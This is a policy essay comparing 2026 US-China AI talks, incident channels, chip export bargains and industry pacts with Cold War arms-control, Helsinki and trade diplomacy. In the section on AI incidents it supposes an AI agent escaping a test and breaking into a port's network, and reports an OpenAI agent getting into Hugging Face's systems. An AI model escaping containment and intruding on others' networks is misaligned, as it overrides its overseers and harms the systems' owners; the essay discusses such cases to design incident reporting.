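| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents | Agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |

The White House and Chinese texts are both very short and almost identical in substance. They differ most clearly over the name. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text kept "AI". Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese list of eight results, puts AI seventh.

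According to the same list, the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The working group is separate from the AI channel and has the advantage of already meeting regularly.

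### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It uses the Chinese term for "super intelligence" once, when relaying what Trump said. It does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue.

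The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on something more specific. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version of the agreement would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second would let software choose every target in an offensive once a general had approved it.

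Also on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Both claims come from American officials. The Chinese readout supports only the general principle of human control, which Xi had already stated in September. A week later, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Lima statement was narrower, but both presidents had affirmed it.

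The incident channel is at a similarly early stage, with no published procedure as of early December. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents, and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) described it as still being set up. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would count.

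### Why an AI incident is harder to report

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. Their purpose is to help each side understand the other, so that a misunderstanding is less likely to escalate. They do not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan thinks that Cold War experience can help, but that today's technology and rivalry are different enough to create new problems.

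One difference is that the country harmed by an AI incident may not know who caused it. When two warships collided, both crews saw it happen, often with cameras running, and each ship flew a flag. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an intrusion coming from rented servers in a third country, but they cannot tell whether it came from criminals, the American military or a faulty experiment. The company has records that would show the cause, but it may take days to notice the escape, and its lawyers may advise silence. If Washington finds out and warns Beijing, it reveals what American models can do and perhaps which software flaw the agent used, and Beijing still has to decide whether to believe the warning.

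Part of this has already happened, as the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic showed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may have too little time and information to tell such a failure from an attack.

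The Accident Measures Agreement fits this problem better than the naval rules. It covered events inside one country that the other might misread, and it relied on the country that had the accident to report it. But the weapons belonged to governments, which could expect their own officers to tell them if one went missing. Xiao writes that with AI, companies and universities have the knowledge, while the state has the authority to manage a crisis. An AI channel would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents quickly to their own government. Even that rule would not cover open-weight models, because a developer may never learn what others do with downloaded copies.

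The 1971 agreement also listed the events that called for a message. Writing such a list for AI is harder. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* quotes another analyst, Sisson, who observes that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of military AI crisis is. The channel will fill with routine hacking complaints if the threshold for sending a message is too low, and officials will argue over whether to use it while an incident is still spreading if the threshold is too high. A short list of clear cases, such as an AI agent running on foreign networks outside its developer's control, would at least give them a starting point.

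Some naval practice could apply directly to uncrewed craft. A ship that cannot steer hoists two black balls so that others keep clear. War on the Rocks proposes that the United States and China agree on a similar signal for uncrewed craft that are out of control, and extend their agreements on encounters at sea and in the air to cover uncrewed craft. It also reports that scenario exercises suggest these measures may not work in a full-blown crisis.

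The US-China rivalry also differs from the Cold War one. The Stimson Center notes that the US and the Soviet Union made their agreements while relations were already improving and both wanted to spend less on arms. Their forces were also roughly equal and met all over the world, so both navies stood to gain from the rules. American and Chinese forces mostly meet close to China, which gives Beijing less reason to make those encounters safer. With AI, the incentives may be uneven in a different way. American companies have the most capable models and have disclosed the most striking escapes, so Washington might at first have more incidents to admit than Beijing.

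China and the United States have their own maritime forum, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use it as a model for a standing forum on AI incidents. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But in August 2022 China cancelled the maritime talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Soviet navy kept attending the annual Incidents at Sea meetings through worse disputes. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a favour it can withdraw, which would make an emergency line unreliable.

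### Talking without a treaty

Several American analysts want to keep the talks modest. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and share some of what it learns. American researchers know more about testing for dangerous abilities, while Chinese officials have more experience regulating AI. Sheehan supports sharing a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary.

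Sheehan hopes each side can learn whether the other has actually worked on the risks it claims to take seriously, though he does not expect either to trust the other's promises. An official's answers to technical questions would soon show whether anyone has done that work. The annual naval reviews were similar in that admirals had to discuss particular events in front of people who understood them. This approach works only if both delegations include people who understand the technical details.

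MacCarthy and Schonander would begin the exchange of technical practices with a short list of problems, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would limit discussion of open-source models to making them more secure, since most Chinese models are open and Beijing would see any pressure on them as an attempt to hold China back.

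R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before the Beijing summit, goes furthest, advising the United States to talk with China but sign nothing. Its main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. By the time Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s, the other navies had spent years planning around limits that no longer bound their rival. R Street prefers the Cold War hotline, which it values for keeping adversaries in contact rather than for producing treaties.

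The Cold War channels relied on signed agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one to create the hotline in 1963, and the 1971 improvements came out of the SALT talks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was also binding. Its rules defined exactly what a captain could complain about and gave the admirals a text to argue over. R Street objects to signing limits on a technology that nobody can check, but a duty to report incidents would not limit anything. Even a signed duty would depend partly on goodwill, though, because a government may be able to hide an incident from the other side.

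### Beijing's suspicions

Chinese officials and scholars support the talks but doubt American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway. Some American proposals feed this suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development while placing "modest constraints" on American capabilities. In the interview where he announced the pledge on military decisions, Bessent also said American companies must keep their lead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

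Beijing also prefers a wider forum. After the September summit, a foreign reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the new arrangement, with its focus on safety and warnings, reflected American thinking more than Chinese. The spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China would keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

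Xiao criticises both governments. Washington asks for cooperation on shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls against the industry it wants to talk to. Beijing asks for serious technical exchange but has never published its own agenda, so the Americans have largely set the agenda. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of each country and building a fuller crisis system later. She also asks both sides to avoid imposing new restrictions just before a meeting.

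In the weeks before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On 16 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*), but Xi still met Trump three days later. Similarly, in May 1972 Nixon mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, with Soviet ships in the harbour, two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Brezhnev still received him, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

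## The Helsinki Final Act, trade deals and the companies that build AI

In the missile and naval agreements, both sides accepted roughly the same restraint. In the Helsinki Final Act and the trade deals of the 1970s, the two sides exchanged different things: acceptance of borders for promises on human rights, and lower tariffs for freer emigration. Some AI proposals would work the same way, most often by exchanging American chips for Chinese safety commitments.

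### Borders for human rights

On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Final Act in Finland's capital. They came from the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every other European country except Albania, according to the Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2019). The Act was a political commitment with no legal force, and every state had to consent to every line. Delegates had sorted their proposals into three "baskets":

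- **Security:** ten principles, including inviolable frontiers, non-intervention and respect for human rights, plus advance notice of large troop manoeuvres.
- **Economics:** cooperation on trade, science, technology and the environment.
- **Humanitarian matters:** contacts between people across the East-West divide, a freer flow of information, and cultural exchange.

Soviet leaders had wanted such a conference since 1954, hoping it would serve as the peace treaty Europe never got after the Second World War and confirm the new borders and communist rule in the east. Western governments agreed to it once they could add humanitarian promises and avoid formally recognising the division of Europe. The Act therefore ruled out changing borders by force but allowed changes by peaceful agreement, which mattered to West Germans who hoped for reunification.

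Moscow got what it wanted on the day of the signing, in exchange for promises it could ignore. Many Americans called the Act a sellout. But in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record violations of the Act, and similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere. That June, Congress created the Helsinki Commission to bring the groups' findings to American diplomats, over the objections of Kissinger's State Department. The signatories also held follow-up conferences, where Western delegates could raise individual cases.

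How much this achieved is disputed. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which grew out of the conference, credits the Act in *On 1 August, landmark Helsinki Final Act turns 25* (2000) with having "significantly contributed to the collapse of the totalitarian regimes". The Helsinki Commission also considers it pivotal. But both bodies owe their existence to the Act, and by the commission's own account, the Soviet government persecuted the monitors in the first decade, emigration fell, and years of meetings in Belgrade and Madrid produced little. Conditions improved only in the later 1980s under Gorbachev, who had other reasons to reform, including a failing economy. The Act probably helped by giving dissidents a text that their own government had signed, but it is hard to separate its effect from Gorbachev's. Kissinger admitted in 2005 that he had not expected the Act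 to matter so much.

The United States and China have no comparable document on AI. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, suggests that one could include the principle that no AI system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. The essay bases this on a statement that American and Chinese experts made in Beijing in 2024. If both governments signed such principles and met regularly to review them, outsiders could compare the text with what each country did.

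That monitoring would be lopsided, though. American researchers and journalists can publicly criticise their country's government and companies, while Chinese critics might be imprisoned like Orlov, whom a Soviet court sentenced to seven years in a labour camp. Evidence would also be harder to get, because few people outside an AI company know what it is training, whereas dissidents knew when the police had arrested a friend.

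### Grain, tariffs and emigration

Kissinger's policy of linkage used trade as its main reward. In July 1972, after a bad harvest, the United States offered the Soviet Union $750 million in credit to buy American grain. Soviet buyers then quietly made separate deals with private grain companies, and bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop at subsidised prices before the US government realised how much they had bought. American food prices rose, and the press called the purchases the "Great Grain Robbery". The Soviet Union made no political concession in return for the trade.

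The trade agreement of October 1972 was more ambitious. The United States promised to tax Soviet goods at the normal rate, known as most-favoured-nation treatment, and the Soviet Union promised to settle its debts from the Second World War. But only Congress could authorise the lower tariffs. In August 1972 the Soviet government had imposed a "diploma tax" on educated people who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews. Senator Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration.

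Kissinger tried to rescue the agreement with a compromise. In October 1974 he and Jackson exchanged letters, which are included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill*. Kissinger wrote that the Soviets had assured him that officials would not punish people who applied to emigrate, would process applications in order, and would keep the diploma tax suspended. He assumed that emigration would rise from its 1973 level. Jackson's reply set a minimum of 60,000 visas a year. In return, the president could waive the amendment for 18 months if he told Congress he had received assurances about Soviet emigration practices. After that, the waiver would need renewal.

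Jackson published the letters at once. The White House soon pointed out that Moscow had given no numbers, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected more broadly, writing to Kissinger that Americans had turned Soviet "explanations" into "some sort of assurances", as JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reported. He added that fewer people now wanted to emigrate. Kissinger defended the compromise before the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December without revealing Gromyko's letter. President Ford signed the Jackson-Vanik amendment into law on 3 January 1975. Eleven days later Kissinger announced that Moscow would not put the trade agreement into force.

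The Soviet government told Washington that the law broke the promise of unconditional normal tariffs and interfered in its domestic affairs. Jackson and Vanik instead blamed a separate law, which limited lending to the Soviet Union by the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, to $300 million over four years, according to JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* says Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion. Jackson had an obvious interest in blaming the credit limit, but more than 100 Soviet Jews gave the same explanation in a letter. Both reasons probably mattered, since Congress had made the condition public and humiliating and then cut most of the reward for accepting it.

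Jackson wanted the amendment to increase Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, but emigration fell at first, from about 35,000 people in 1973 to only about 13,000 in 1975. By 1979 it had risen to about 51,000. According to the encyclopedia entry, emigration rose whenever Moscow wanted American trade, and it reached 213,042 in 1990. Gorbachev was relaxing many other controls by then, so the amendment deserves only part of the credit. Still, it may have worked better as a standing offer over 15 years than as an ultimatum in 1975.

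### Chips for safety

In the AI version of this bargain, "chips for safety", Washington would ease its export controls on advanced chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer rejects the idea, but his only evidence is the failed Geneva meeting of 2024. A stronger objection is that the exchange would be hard to reverse. If Beijing dropped its safety measures, Washington could not take back chips already running in Chinese data centres, whereas it could have restored high tariffs on Soviet goods in a day.

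Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more open to the trade. He supported the chip controls in 2023 but told The Wire China in May 2026 that they had left China only about six months behind. He would keep them for now, but thinks loosening them is worth considering if it would secure an agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. He says his colleague Chris McGuire, who helped to run the controls, replies that the chip shortage will hurt China more as models need more computing power.

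So far the Trump administration has sought money rather than safety concessions in return for letting China buy chips. In January 2026 it lifted the ban on selling China the H200, a powerful but no longer leading Nvidia chip, subject to a 25 percent export tax, according to The Washington Times. By May no sale had gone through, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, blamed Chinese policy. Officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) list the chips as not shipped.

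Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China finally picked up in its third quarter, when it sold $2.4 billion worth from the H200's generation. But on 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder" without a strategy.

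The H200 sale resembles the grain deal more than Jackson-Vanik, since Washington sold something valuable and asked for no political concession. Offering the H200 in a safety deal would probably win few concessions, because China hesitated to accept it even without conditions. Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips. A serious offer would probably have to include the best chips or the machines that make them, which Washington is least willing to sell.

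Washington has meanwhile been tightening other controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to overseas data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule closes a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power abroad. Three days later the Shenzhen summit left the dispute over chips unresolved.

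Renting computing power to Chinese companies might suit a safety bargain better than selling them chips, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer overnight. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, estimates the American lead in computing power under supervised renting and under strict enforcement that also ends H200 sales. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies.

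| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Even with renting, the United States keeps a lead of at least three to one. But by 2030 that lead depends heavily on how many chips China makes for itself, so an offer of access could lose value within a few years. Jackson's amendment had time to work because the Soviet Union kept wanting American trade.

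In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues for keeping AI safety separate from trade because dangers this large should not become bargaining chips. The Jackson-Vanik amendment partly supports her argument, since once Washington tied emigration to trade, a dispute about trade put emigration at risk too.

### Threatening to restrict trade

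Washington could also threaten China with a loss instead of offering a gain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start from the view that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual slowdown.

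The China Focus essay takes a useful test from the political scientist William Norris. Economic pressure works when the country applying it needs the trade less than its target does, the target cannot buy the goods elsewhere, and the demand is small enough to concede. Jackson-Vanik did badly on this test in 1975, because the Soviet Union could borrow from Western Europe and Japan, and its leaders considered emigration an internal matter.

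A threat against China would face stronger resistance. China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earth supply, which manufacturers need for electronics, and it restricted exports in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets an earlier American reversal on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, partly as an admission that such pressure works. Trade in ordinary goods is also easy to reroute. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies bought more from countries such as Vietnam and Mexico.

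Goldstein and Salib have the better case on the size of the demand. Beijing would concede less by joining a slowdown that binds both countries than by accepting inferiority. But a public threat would make even that concession look like surrender, as Jackson's published letters did with Moscow's concession on emigration. Trade pressure on the Soviet Union also took years to show results, while the American lead in AI is measured in months. And Washington could check Soviet compliance by counting emigrants, whereas a slowdown in AI would be much harder to verify, for the same reasons that compute limits are harder to verify than missile limits.

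### Who gains from the race

The missiles that SALT limited belonged to governments. Private contractors built the American ones, but the US government was their only customer and could stop ordering. AI companies sell to the public, and their investors expect fast growth. Ferguson cites forecasts that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. He calculates that a 10 percent return on the higher figure would require about $900 billion in annual profit, on revenue of $2.7 trillion. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China. The company therefore has far more to lose from a slowdown at home than from a ban on sales to China.

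A short lead gives companies another reason not to pause. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, put China three to six months behind, but adds that nobody can be certain. Mallaby's estimate and Finke's seven months are close to that. If these estimates are right, American companies could lose their whole lead if they alone paused for six months.

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, so Washington should tighten its controls. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips. Each position suits the business of the people who hold it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia sells chips.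 Either position could still be right, but these interests are a reason for governments to get technical advice from elsewhere.

Companies can also influence the controls that Washington would bargain with. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. The department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after the case became a public scandal.

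### Models that nobody can recall

Under SALT, a government could scrap a submarine's launchers and the other side could confirm it by satellite. Nobody can verifiably scrap an open-weight model, because anyone may hold a copy. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American companies that use Chinese models.

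An agreement could therefore cover only future releases, and the longer it is delayed, the more models it will miss. Mallaby's main fear is an open-weight model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. The two governments may share an interest in preventing this. According to MacCarthy, by July China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting access to approved users. He suggests that American sites hosting open models should accept foreign ones only after they pass safety tests. That would make dangerous models harder to find, though a determined user could still download them from a foreign site.

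### A pact among the companies

Ferguson also wants all the leading AI developers to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public once criminals and hostile states are certain to use them. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting for control of a new market that no regulator can restrain. He thinks a détente with China would make such an agreement easier by reducing the pressure to compete.

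Ferguson is scathing about the nearest existing arrangement, Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos. OpenAI stayed out and proposed its own scheme. Ferguson sees Glasswing as a display of strength aimed at Anthropic's rivals, and says it could become a cartel. His own pact would invite the same suspicion. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold products back, so the companies would probably need the government's permission, and someone would have to punish any company that broke the agreement.

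Ferguson mentions an industry that managed something similar. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, every American nuclear utility joined a body that set and checked safety standards. But the utilities were backed by a government regulator, and because they mostly served separate regions, they did not lose customers to each other by being careful. An AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that does not. The Center for American Progress noted in September that neither company that had discussed pacing had begun a formal pause.

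The pact also has a gap, because it covers only public releases, and the models behind the hacks disclosed in July were internal ones.

### Can governments control the companies?

The commercial race may be easier to control than it looks. China Focus counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier of AI in both countries together, most of them closely tied to the state. That is few enough for an official to call all their heads into one room. American trade restrictions on China, by comparison, had to reach some 50,000 exporters.

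The US government has also shown it can stop a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare* called this a de facto licensing system, although Trump's executive order describes the review of new models as voluntary. China already reviews AI products before release, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily extend those reviews to cover safety.

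These powers would help carry out an agreement on who gets access to dangerous models. They would be less useful for a deal to slow AI development, because a company can keep training a model that it isn't allowed to sell. For that, both governments would need similar power over training, and the US government would have to use it against companies whose spending supports much of the American stock market.
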